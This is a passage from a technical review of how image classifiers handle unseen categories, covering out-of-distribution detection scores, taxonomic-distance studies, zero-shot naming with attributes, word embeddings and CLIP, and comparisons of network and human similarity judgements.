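Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to the score will solve the problem. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs. Training does not require it to learn what separates both from aeroplanes, so it may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the aeroplane activates the features it uses to identify cats. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and scores based on features measure distance from the training images, but neither measures whether the image belongs to a new category.

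Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Either account of unseen objects would predict this, since of the three training classes, cats look most like dogs and are also their closest relatives.

Textures is a collection of images of surface patterns, which have no taxonomic relation to categories such as animals or furniture. ImageNet classifiers gave its "striped" images scores about as high as those for known images, and detection of them as unknown was close to chance. Shared visual features are the obvious explanation. However, about a fifth of Textures overlaps with ImageNet's categories, according to a check cited in *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), so some of the striped images may show known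 objects.

Much of this agrees with the Familiarity Hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer describe what the maximum logit measures, and Li and colleagues explain why training leads to it. Li and colleagues also identify a failure that the hypothesis doesn't cover. ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several known categories produce more uncertainty than other known images, and the scores separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The important objects in these photographs are all familiar, but no single label is clearly the best fit.

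The claim that the errors are irreducible is less secure. To estimate the best possible performance, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, although a real detector has no unknown images to train on. Even with a very large version of DINOv2, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. A nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features. Practical detectors did much worse than the linear classifier, largely because they could not identify the relevant features in advance. The features that worked best for one set of unknown images did poorly on others.

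Adding an "unknown" category to the training data has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice.

### Features that the chosen label ignores

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that standard scores register missing familiarity. Their explanation, which they call the attenuation hypothesis, is that each category gives near-zero weights to many features that matter only for other categories. If the jaguar's weight for cushions were 0 instead of −1, the sofa's jaguar logit would be 8 instead of 6. The cushions would have no effect on that logit, even though the cushion feature would still be strongly active.

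Their method, COSTARR, brings the ignored features back. It takes the category k with the highest logit and joins two lists into one list v: the features z_j and the weighted features w_kj z_j. The score is

S(x) = λ × ½(1 + cos(v, v̄_k))

where v̄_k is the average list for training images of category k, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and λ is the maximum logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image scores low if its features form an unusual pattern for the category, even if its logit is high. In one example, 40 pictures of an ImageNet category had an average logit of 8.96, and the unknown pictures most easily confused with it had 8.14. Their average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

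The table shows results on NINCO, a set of images chosen to contain no ImageNet categories. The measure is like AUROC, except that a known image counts as a success only if the network also labels it correctly.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Pattern of weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Pattern of unweighted features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
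| Both patterns, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

COSTARR recognises unknown objects better than the maximum logit does with the same trained networks, so part of the weakness lies in the score rather than the features. This suggests that a classifier's features contain useful information that the maximum logit misses, but it doesn't refute the Familiarity Hypothesis, which concerns the standard scores.

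The table gives less support to the idea that unfamiliar features produce the gain. In the two newer networks, the weighted features alone do almost as well as the full method, even though the weights have supposedly removed the novelty from them. Most of the improvement in those networks seems to come from comparing the whole pattern with the category's average instead of summing its features, and a missing feature changes that pattern just as an extra one does. ResNet-50 shows a large difference between weighted and unweighted features, but those versions also chose the label by similarity, so the low figure of 0.365 may partly reflect mislabelled known images.

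Rabinowitz and colleagues also point out that studies have found conflicting results on whether unknown objects activate features more weakly or more strongly overall. The difference between 10 and 6 active features may therefore not hold for every network.

### Species one to seven steps away

None of these experiments grades the unknown objects by how closely they are related to the known ones. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues did this in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, using iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. All the networks started from random weights, because ImageNet pretraining might have included some of the "unknown" animals.

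Each new species was graded by its taxonomic distance from the nearest known species. For the bird networks, a new species is one step away if its genus is known and two steps away if only its family is known. Other vertebrates are five steps away, other animals, such as insects, are six, and plants and fungi are seven.

Detection with the maximum logit was hardest at one step, with an AUROC of 68.0 (on a scale of 100) for birds and 75.3 for insects. It generally improved with taxonomic distance but got worse between six steps and seven. Lang and colleagues suggest that the most distant organisms were harder to detect than closer ones because the networks had often been trained on photographs with plants in the background, so plants activated familiar features. They did not test this explanation, for example by removing the backgrounds.

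Training on broad groups did not help the networks detect new broad groups. A network trained only to sort birds into orders had an AUROC of 73.2 for detecting birds from unseen orders, and networks trained on species did better. This is some evidence against the idea that detection relies on features shared by whole branches of the taxonomy, though species labels also give a network more to learn from.

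Lang and colleagues then tried to remove the taxonomy from the features. In hierarchy-adversarial training, the network has an extra output layer for each higher level, such as genus and family. The shared features have to minimise

L = L_species − λ (L_genus + L_family + …)

where each term is the cross-entropy loss at one level. The extra layers learn to predict genus and family as well as they can. When the corrections pass back from them into the rest of the network, the program reverses their sign, so the features change in ways that make those predictions worse. The aim is to discourage features that related species share, such as a general gull shape, and favour those of a single species.

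In the adversarial version, the AUROC at one step rose from 68.0 to 69.9 for birds and from 75.3 to 76.6 for insects, with almost no change in accuracy on known species. At larger distances, detection got worse. The gain at one step is hard to attribute to the loss of hierarchy, because training that encouraged hierarchy also raised the AUROC, to 69.3 for birds and 76.6 for insects. The adversarial version had a clearer advantage in the area under the precision–recall curve, with 69.1 against 65.9 for birds.

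The study can't separate the effects of taxonomy and appearance. Lang and colleagues say they assume that taxonomic distance goes along with visual difference, and they did not measure how alike the species look. A new gull may go undetected because it belongs to a known genus or because it is white and grey like the other gulls. Testing classifiers on mimics could separate the two explanations. Hoverflies look like wasps but belong to the order of flies, so for a classifier trained on wasps and no flies, they would be four taxonomic steps from the known species but still resemble them.

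### Which known label an undetected object gets

When a classifier fails to recognise an object as unknown, the label it assigns often fits both the visual-feature and taxonomic accounts. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a photograph of two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species that ImageNet lacks, which a network labelled "rock beauty". The rock beauty is also a reef fish, and the ten training images most similar to the photograph were all from the rock beauty class.

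In other cases, classifiers match unknown objects to unrelated categories. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) used photographs of house numbers to test a network trained on CIFAR-100. The photographs that the network's features placed closest to the known categories showed 2s, 5s and 6s in a wavy typeface, which looked like worms. Ge and colleagues found that CLIP could mistake a butterfly for a papillon, a small dog with large, spread ears, when it had only dog breeds to choose from. They suggest that the shape and colour of the ears caused the mistake. But "papillon" is French for butterfly, and CLIP learned from text as well as pictures, so the name may have contributed.

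Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, left one category out of training and counted how often a network gave an image from that category the same label as the most similar training image. They measured similarity both in pixels and in the features of a separate network trained on the same known categories.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (broad groups) | ImageNet (100 categories) |
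|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if labels were random | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Label of nearest image in pixels | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| Label of nearest image in features | 82% | 66% | 12% |

Even the crude pixel measure predicted labels better than chance in every network. Adversarial training raised the agreement in pixels on CIFAR-10 to between 34% and 37%. The much higher agreement in features is harder to interpret, because training on category labels had shaped those features. If the features of related categories had moved closer together for reasons other than appearance, that would also have affected which image was nearest.

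How one reads the network's output also affects the answer. Sodano, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity*, trained a network to label every pixel of a driving scene, with motorcycles and trains left out. They then compared two ways of finding the most similar known category. One picks the highest logit. The other compares the whole list of logits, f, with the average list for each category:

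s_k = exp(−½ Σ_c (f_c − μ_kc)² / σ_kc²)

where μ_kc and σ_kc² are the mean and variance of logit c for pixels of category k.

The two methods can label the leopard-print sofa differently, even with the same network. The sofa's logits for jaguar, armchair and brown bear are 6, 4 and −1. A real jaguar's are 12, −2 and 6, and those of an armchair with activations of 3 for cushions, 1 for legs and 0 for the rest are −2, 7 and −2. The sofa's highest logit is for jaguar, a label based on its spots. But if all the variances are equal, its three logits are closer to the armchair's (a distance of 8.6) than to the jaguar's (11), which gives a label that agrees with the taxonomy.

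Sodano and colleagues checked the answers against a handmade table that lists "car" as the category most similar to a motorcycle and "truck" as the one most similar to a train. The category with the highest logit matched the table for 39.9% of motorcycle pixels and 27.6% of train pixels. Comparing whole lists raised these figures to 58.9% and 49.9%. The table mixes appearance with function. Only motorcycles and trains were missing from training, so "bicycle" was presumably available, and a motorcycle arguably looks more like a bicycle than like a car. A motorcycle pixel labelled "bicycle" would count as an error, and the number of such pixels can't be worked out from the published accuracies.

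In *ProHOC*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) tested whether images of unseen categories received labels from the right branch of the taxonomy. They trained ResNet-50 on specific categories, then added up the probabilities of the categories in each branch. The branch with the highest total was correct for 68.5% of these images from ImageNet, 73.6% from the wildlife collection iNaturalist and 50.3% from a collection of aircraft.

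The aircraft tree groups planes by manufacturer, and planes from different manufacturers can look much alike. When Wallin and colleagues trained separate networks directly on the broader labels, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on aircraft, to 67.3%, but by only 1.6 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on iNaturalist. Plausibly, ordinary training already groups animals and household objects by branch because their branches look distinctive, while a network needs labels to learn what distinguishes one manufacturer's planes from another's. The collections also differ in size and tree depth, so there may be other explanations.

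Wallin and colleagues use these networks to build a classifier that can label an object "some other kind of dog" instead of just "unknown", which is also the goal of *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026). They caution that the approach can't be expected to work if related categories share no visible features.

None of these studies compares the visually nearest label with the taxonomically nearest one for the same unknown objects, and a search found no other study that does. Such a comparison could use classes that look alike but are far apart in the taxonomy. Before their ImageNet test, Wallin and colleagues rearranged parts of the tree to follow appearance, because the original put laptops nine steps from computer keyboards.

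## Naming unseen categories from descriptions and words

A detector that flags a dolphin as unknown avoids calling it a shark but doesn't name it. Zero-shot methods find a name by combining the image's visual features with side information, such as a list of a dolphin's properties or the way people use the word "dolphin". This side information can reflect taxonomy, because related things tend to have similar descriptions and names that appear in similar sentences.

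### Scoring a list of attributes

In *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) described categories by attributes, nameable properties such as "striped" that many categories share. They assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and took the descriptions from an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. Some attributes concern shape or colour, but others, such as where an animal lives, are not directly visible in a photograph.

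Their main method, direct attribute prediction, trains a detector for each attribute on pictures of seen animals. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the score of an unseen category c for a picture x as

score(c) = Π_m p(a_m^c | x) / p(a_m^c)

where a_m^c is the value of attribute m in the description of c (present or absent), p(a_m^c | x) is the probability that the detector gives to this value, and p(a_m^c) is how common the value is among the seen categories. The category with the highest product supplies the name.

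Suppose a system trained without images of zebras or tigers receives a photograph of a zebra standing in long grass. The numbers below are invented.

| Attribute | Detector's probability | Share of seen categories | Factor for zebra | Factor for tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 | 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 |
| Hooves | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.4 = 1 | 0.6/0.6 = 1 |
| Eats meat | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 |
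| **Product** | | | **6.3** | **2.7** |

The system correctly answers "zebra". The stripes are the clearest feature in the picture, but they favour both candidates equally, and the grass hides the hooves, so the decision depends on diet. The photograph doesn't show diet, so the diet detector must have relied on visible features that correlated with eating plants in the training pictures, such as a long muzzle or a grassy background. The formula contains no taxonomic tree, but an attribute like diet follows the tree's branches more closely than it follows any one visual pattern.

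Indirect attribute prediction starts from an ordinary classifier of seen categories and works out the attributes from its answers:

p(a_m | x) = Σ_k p(a_m | y_k) p(y_k | x)

where p(y_k | x) is the probability of seen category k. If the classifier gives the zebra picture 60% for horse, 30% for skunk and 10% for lion, the probability of stripes is 0.3, because only the skunk has them. Hooves get 0.6 and eating meat 0.4. With the same shares as before, zebra scores 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.7 and tiger 0.8. The picture's resemblance to seen categories now determines everything that the system can infer about its attributes.

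A presentation by Gao (2016), which has the same title as the paper, gives the results for ten unseen animals. Direct prediction named 40.5% of the pictures correctly and indirect prediction 27.8%, compared with 10% for guessing and 65.9% for ordinary classification with labelled examples. The indirect result shows that a plain classifier's answers for an unseen animal contain useful information about what the animal is, but not whether the animal resembled its relatives or just other animals with the same attributes.

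### When detectors learn the wrong property

An attribute detector may learn something other than its intended attribute. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, ask how a system could learn "furry" and "brown" separately if all its training pictures show furry brown bears. Some attributes also look very different on different objects, as bumpiness does on a road and in a rash.

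In the zebra example, suppose most striped animals in the training data ate meat. The meat detector might then respond partly to stripes and give the zebra picture 0.6 instead of 0.3. The zebra's product falls to 4.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 3.6 and the tiger's rises to 4.5 × 1 × 1.2 = 5.4, so the system answers "tiger" even though the description of the zebra is still correct.

Jayaraman and Grauman confirmed in a simulation that every method they tested named unseen animals perfectly when the attribute predictions were perfect. The descriptions were therefore enough to identify the animals, and the errors came from predicting attributes from the images. Their own method estimates how often each attribute detector is wrong and gives more weight to the reliable ones. For example, if the "grey" detector responds to only 60% of grey things, the method accounts for the many elephants it will probably miss.

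| Method | Animals | Mixed objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 40.5% | 18.1% | 52.5% |
| Error rates estimated on seen categories | 43.0% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Error rates estimated on unseen categories | 54.2% | 33.5% | 66.7% |

The last row is only a theoretical limit, since a real system has no labelled pictures of the unseen categories. It is 7 to 12 percentage points higher than the row before it, so the detectors made different errors on new categories than on familiar ones. A detector that responded only to stripes should have carried over better. Jayaraman and Grauman also tried estimating the error rates from the seen categories whose descriptions were most like those of the unseen ones, but this made almost no difference, apparently because categories with similar descriptions didn't produce similar errors.

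### Replacing attributes with word embeddings

Describing thousands of categories by hand takes a lot of work. In *DeViSE* (2013), Frome, Corrado and colleagues instead learned the relations between categories from 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia. They trained a small network to predict the words near a given word, which gives each word an embedding, a list of 500 or 1,000 numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings.

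The nine terms embedded closest to "tiger shark" were all sharks, which fits a taxonomy. But the terms closest to "car" included "dealership" along with "sports car" and "sedans". Word embeddings therefore capture other kinds of semantic relatedness as well as closeness in a taxonomy.

Frome and colleagues then removed the last layer of an ImageNet classifier and trained a table of weights, M, to convert its visual features v(x) into a position among the word embeddings. For a picture whose correct label has embedding t_y, the loss is

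L = Σ_{j≠y} max(0, 0.1 − t_y·M v(x) + t_j·M v(x))

The loss is zero once the correct word scores at least 0.1 higher than every other word. After training, the system can output any word that has an embedding, including the names of categories without labelled pictures.

Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, found a simpler method, ConSE, which leaves the classifier unchanged. ConSE takes the classifier's T most probable seen categories and averages their word embeddings, weighted by probability:

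f(x) = (1/Z) Σ_t p(y_t | x) s(y_t)

where s(y_t) is the embedding of the name of category y_t, and Z is the sum of the T probabilities. The answer is the unseen word whose embedding has the highest cosine with f(x). If a picture gets 60% for lion and 40% for tiger, f(x) lies between the two words and probably close to "liger", a cross between the two animals.

The leopard-print sofa shows the limits of this approach. The invented network gave it 88% for jaguar and 12% for armchair. Suppose that the embeddings have only two numbers, with jaguar at (1, 0) and armchair at (0, 1), and that the unseen words are leopard at (0.96, 0.28) and sofa at (0.28, 0.96). The weighted average is

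f = 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1) = (0.88, 0.12)

ConSE's combined vector has a cosine of 0.99 with "leopard" and 0.41 with "sofa", so ConSE names the sofa a leopard. With the other version of the network, which gave 27% for jaguar and 73% for armchair, the cosines are 0.60 with "leopard" and 1.00 with "sofa", so the answer is "sofa". The word embeddings are the same in both cases. ConSE uses them to convert the classifier's visual judgement into a new word, but they can't correct a mistake in that judgement.

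ConSE's test results also suggest that the classifier's first choice matters most. Norouzi and colleagues tested it on 1,589 unseen ImageNet labels within two steps of a seen label in the hierarchy. Its first answer was correct for 9.4% of pictures when it averaged ten seen categories and for 9.3% when it used only the most probable one. DeViSE reached 6.0%. Averaging helped ConSE more with longer lists of answers. The correct label was among its first 20 answers for 41.8% of pictures with averaging and 38.7% without.

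When ConSE could also choose seen labels, its accuracy on the same unseen objects fell from 9.4% to 0.3%. ConSE's design makes this likely because a confident classifier puts f(x) almost exactly on the word vector for a seen category. DeViSE doesn't build its answer from seen words, but its accuracy also fell, from 6.0% to 0.8%. Both systems gave most unseen objects a seen label first, even though suitable words were available.

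### Whether the errors become closer in meaning

Frome and colleagues claimed that information from text makes a classifier's errors more reasonable. They measured this with hierarchical precision at k, the share of a system's first k answers that are among the labels closest to the correct one in the ImageNet hierarchy.

On seen categories, the plain classifier scored 0.319 on this measure at k = 20 without using any text. DeViSE with 500-number embeddings scored 0.341, almost 7% higher, though its first answer was correct slightly less often, at 53.2% compared with 55.6%. A version with random embeddings in place of the learned ones scored only 0.248, so the improvement depended on the relations between words.

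For unseen categories, the table compares systems that could all give seen labels. Only DeViSE and ConSE could also give unseen ones.

| Distance from seen labels | System | First 2 answers | First 5 | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two steps | Plain classifier | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.174 | 0.179 |
| | DeViSE | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| | ConSE | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.260 | 0.271 |
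| Up to three steps | Plain classifier | 0.053 | 0.157 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| | DeViSE | 0.053 | 0.192 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| | ConSE | 0.061 | 0.211 | 0.225 | 0.240 |

The plain classifier had the best score for the first two answers on the closest categories, even though it could never give the correct label. Frome and colleagues attribute this to the visual similarity of close neighbours in the hierarchy.

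The advantage of the text-based systems on longer lists is harder to interpret, because it probably comes partly from their larger vocabulary. The 20 labels closest to an unseen kind of sea lion are likely to include other unseen sea lions, which the plain classifier can't name. The largest improvement that Frome and colleagues report, 82%, comes from comparing DeViSE, restricted to unseen labels, with the plain classifier (0.236 against 0.130). When both could give seen labels, the improvement was 65%.

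Words can also introduce errors that visual resemblance or taxonomy would be unlikely to cause. DeViSE's suggestions for a photograph of a Steller sea lion included a turtle, a turtleneck and a flip-flop. The turtleneck probably comes from the ambiguity of "turtle", which is also a name for the sweater in WordNet.

### Building a classifier from related categories

Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning*, used word meaning at an earlier stage. Their method first builds a list of weights for each unseen category and then applies the weights to the picture's features, as an ordinary classifier does. The weights for category c are a blend of base classifiers v_r:

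w_c = Σ_r s_cr v_r, where s_cr = exp(−d(a_c, b_r)) / Σ_q exp(−d(a_c, b_q))

Here a_c is the description or word embedding of category c, b_r is the corresponding list for base classifier r, and d measures the distance between them. Categories with similar descriptions therefore get similar weights. The standard version has one base classifier for each seen category.

With the invented network's own classifiers as the base, a "sofa" classifier might be 80% armchair, 10% jaguar and 10% brown bear. Its logit for the leopard-print sofa is the same blend of those categories' logits, 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.7. A "leopard" classifier made of 80% jaguar, 10% armchair and 10% brown bear gets 5.1, so this method also chooses "leopard".

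Changpinyo and colleagues compared two photographs of Persian cats, an unseen category. The seen categories with the closest descriptions were Chihuahuas, collies and Siamese cats. The method named one photograph correctly but labelled the other "chimpanzee", with "rat" and "raccoon" as its next guesses. It also mistook a photograph of a prairie warbler for a barn swallow, although the closest seen categories were all warblers. According to Changpinyo and colleagues, the misclassified photographs looked unlike the seen categories with similar descriptions.

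The ten possible answers for the Persian cat included "leopard", which should have ranked high if the network had placed the animal in the cat branch without recognising the kind of cat. It wasn't among the first three answers. Changpinyo and colleagues chose these photographs as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the network places unseen animals outside their branch.

The method did better when the descriptions came from people. On the ten unseen animals, accuracy was 57.5% with 1,000-dimensional word embeddings, 69.7% with the 85 attributes and 76.3% with both. Attributes describe an animal's appearance more directly than word embeddings do, but they also include habits and habitats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visible features.

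Changpinyo and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes with taxonomic distance. They had the method assign each picture one of 20,345 unseen ImageNet labels, then grouped the pictures by how far their category was from the nearest seen one. Every group had the same list of possible labels, so the differences in accuracy were not due to longer lists being harder. Accuracy was highest within two steps, lower at three and lowest beyond that, for both their method and ConSE. The study did not control for appearance, so either shared visual features or taxonomy could explain the result.

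### Test categories that the network had already seen

Most of these systems use features from a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Xian and colleagues found that those categories included six of the ten "unseen" animals in the standard test, among them the Persian cat, the leopard and the chimpanzee. The network behind the Persian cat errors had therefore been trained on labelled pictures of Persian cats. ImageNet's categories also included seven of the twelve unseen categories in a test with mixed objects, including the zebra, but only one of the 50 in a widely used bird test.

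Xian and colleagues replaced the test categories with ones outside ImageNet's 1,000 and reran all the methods with features from the same newer network.

| Method | Animals, original test | Animals, corrected test | Birds, original test | Birds, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 57.1% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| ConSE | 63.6% | 45.6% | 36.7% | 34.3% |
| DeViSE | 72.9% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
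| Synthesized classifiers | 72.2% | 54.0% | 54.1% | 55.6% |

Accuracy fell by 13 to 19 percentage points on animals, where the overlap was large, and changed little on birds, where there was almost none. The new animals may also have been harder to identify, but Xian and colleagues noticed that all the methods did better on the overlapping categories than on the others. Results were less consistent on the mixed objects, where synthesized classifiers fell from 39.7% to 23.9% and DeViSE rose from 35.4% to 39.8%.

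Some of the early success at naming unseen categories came from features that the network had already learned for those same categories. A network can identify zebras from a description much more easily if it has already learned to distinguish them from other animals.

### Matching pictures with text

CLIP replaces the fixed word embeddings with a network that converts any text into an embedding. Its developers trained this network and an image network together on captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture and its caption would get similar embeddings. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, write its rule for classifying a picture x as

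label = argmax_c s(φ_I(x), φ_L(f(c)))

where φ_I and φ_L are the image and text networks, f(c) is the sentence "A photo of a c.", and s is the similarity of the two embeddings. The category whose sentence is most similar to the picture becomes the label.

CLIP's rule resembles DeViSE's, but its word embeddings depend on pictures as well as text. DeViSE learned where to put "zebra" entirely from text, while CLIP's training moves "zebra" towards pictures with zebra captions. A word's position in CLIP therefore reflects both what the thing looks like and how people write about it. If CLIP confuses two categories, we can't tell from the positions of their names whether the cause was how the things look or how people write about them.

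Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, tried to make the visible features explicit. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for features that would help to identify each category in a photograph, such as a tiger's stripes and claws. Their score for a category is the average match between the picture and its descriptions:

s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ_{d∈D(c)} φ(d, x)

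where D(c) is the set of descriptions, each of which also contains the category's name, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's measure of how well description d fits the picture. With a small version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 58.5% to 63.0%. In one example, CLIP alone had labelled an airliner an albatross, which belongs to an entirely different branch but also has long wings and appears against the sky. The descriptions led to the correct answer because the picture matched several features of an airliner and few of a bird.

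### Random words in place of descriptions

Roth and colleagues doubted that the content of the descriptions caused the improvement. GPT-3 had given some categories properties that rarely occur together, such as "steamed" and "fried", and had described Peking duck, a food, as having webbed feet. Roth's team repeated the tests with random words ("foot loud") and meaningless strings of characters in place of the descriptions.

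| Text added to the category name | Average of eight datasets | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite images | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 62.0% | 51.3% | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6% | 63.1% | 52.5% | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% | 63.3% | 52.4% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| A broad concept, such as "food" | 59.0% | 62.0% | 52.2% | 48.9% | 43.2% |

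On average, the random text worked as well as the descriptions. The improvement on ImageNet was also much smaller than Menon and Vondrick reported, because Roth and colleagues began every sentence, including those for plain CLIP, with "A photo of". This raised plain CLIP's score from 58.5% to 62.0%.

Their explanation is that averaging over many versions of a sentence gives a more reliable embedding for the category name, whatever the added words are. A further test supports this. Using only the description that best matched the picture lowered accuracy, when it should have raised accuracy if the details mattered.

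The descriptions may still help a little. On textures, they added 0.8 percentage points, while random text added nothing. With two other versions of CLIP, descriptions averaged slightly higher than random text, at 69.1% against 69.0% and 54.8% against 54.2%. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) also notes that both language-model descriptions and random strings improve performance.

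The broad concepts in the last row, such as "bird" and "food", are taxonomic branches that contain the categories, but every candidate in a dataset gets the same one, so it can't favour close relatives over distant ones. Roth and colleagues suggest that the concept clarifies ambiguous names such as "boxer", which means a dog in a list of animals but could otherwise mean an athlete. ImageNet and textures have the same scores as plain CLIP because no useful concept covers all their categories. About three-fifths of the average gain came from the satellite images, where the added concept was "land use".

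### Names newer than the model

All the descriptions in these comparisons included a name that CLIP probably knew already. Menon and Vondrick observe that CLIP can use the word "hen" because the word often appears near pictures of hens online. A caption is a kind of label, so a category can be called "zero-shot" because CLIP wasn't trained on the dataset used to test it, even though CLIP's training data contain many captioned examples of that category. Accuracy on common birds, pets and foods is therefore weak evidence about unseen categories.

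Menon and Vondrick also tested names that became popular only after CLIP's training. They chose the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and Wordle, a word game that spread widely in January 2022. They mixed pictures of each into ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and searched for them with CLIP. Using the name alone, CLIP found none of the Wordle pictures in its first ten results and 10% of those of the *Ever Given*. The one ship it found had its name painted on the side. With GPT-3's descriptions, CLIP found all the pictures of both.

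Random words could not have produced this result, because they contain no information about either category. The two studies are therefore compatible. Descriptions of visible features add little when the model has already learned to connect a category's name with pictures, but they can compensate when it hasn't.

The evidence is limited to two categories and at most ten pictures of each. (The paper reports five, but its results for the *Ever Given* imply ten.) CLIP's training data also presumably included many container ships and many grids of letters, so only the names were new. The test doesn't show how well CLIP would identify an object whose parts or surface were also unfamiliar.

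An accurate description of visible features can also match animals from another branch of the taxonomy. Menon and Vondrick searched for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", and two of the first ten pictures were of Chow Chows, a breed of dog. The fur is an obvious reason, but they point out that the breed's Chinese name contains the word for lion, which may also have influenced CLIP. Another search, for a jaguar described as a "large, stocky cat", favoured stock photographs of jaguars.

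Newer methods can make descriptions more accurate by basing them on pictures. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model describes ten images of each category, and a language model combines these into one description of their shared features. This avoids mistakes such as saying that Peking duck has webbed feet. But someone must first collect and label ten pictures of every category, so the descriptions contain information from labelled examples. A test of whether a system can name a new kind of object from words alone would need descriptions from a source that had not used such pictures.

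## Similarity judgements of networks and people compared

Naming an unseen object requires a list of candidate names, but judging similarity does not, so a similarity judgement can show whether a network represents an unlabelled lizard as more like a fern or more like a dog. People can make the same judgement, and researchers usually compare networks and people with the odd-one-out task. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which leaves the most similar pair. They may pair a lizard with a dog when the third picture is a fern, but will probably pair the dog with the third picture if it shows a cat. Because the choice depends on the third picture, researchers test each pair with many different ones.

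### How a network answers

An ordinary classifier can't follow the instruction, so researchers calculate an answer from its features just before the output. The similarity of pictures i and j is the dot product of their feature lists:

S_ij = z_i·z_j

Of three pictures, the two most similar form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. Softmax turns the three pairwise similarities into probabilities.

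| Feature | Lizard | Fern | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green surface | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Leafy background | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Legs | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The similarity of the lizard and the fern is 2×2 + 1×2 + 1×0 = 6. The lizard and the dog score 3, and the fern and the dog score 2. The network has a 93.6% probability of pairing the lizard with the fern, which makes the dog the odd one out.

If we double every value in the legs row, the lizard and the dog have a similarity of 9, and the other two similarities stay the same. The fern is now the odd one out, with a probability of 95.2%. The network had already detected the lizard's legs, but they had too little weight in the comparison. A network that groups a lizard with plants may therefore still have the features needed to group it with animals.

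### Visual and semantic dimensions

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) investigates which properties people and networks rely on. It compares 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object with 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. The simulated choices used 24,102 pictures of the same kinds of object. VGG-16 had no label for many of these objects.

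They then searched for a short list of dimensions that could reproduce each set of choices. Each object gets a weight of zero or more on every dimension, and objects with high weights on the same dimensions count as similar. The method starts with 150 dimensions, pushes most of the weights to zero and drops dimensions on which hardly any objects have weight. It ended with 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

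Two members of the laboratory rated each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear after looking at the pictures with high weights on it. They didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from the network. They agreed on 82% of the ratings, and a third rater settled the rest. Most of the human dimensions were semantic and only a few were mixed, while a larger share of the network's were visual or mixed. The raters rated five of the 68 human dimensions and six of the network's 70 as unclear.

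The same difference appeared in four other networks. CLIP, a network trained with text, relied less on visual dimensions than the other networks but still more than people did. A check that used a text embedding instead of raters gave a similar pattern, so rater bias probably doesn't explain the result.

The ratings describe what the pictures have in common, which may not be what the network responds to. If every picture with a high weight shows an animal, a rater will reasonably call the dimension semantic, even if the network has grouped the pictures by fur and eyes. One of VGG-16's dimensions closely matched a human dimension for animals, but it had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. The high values for cages could arise without a feature for animals as such, if cages share a pattern with some animals' skin or often appear in photographs of animals.

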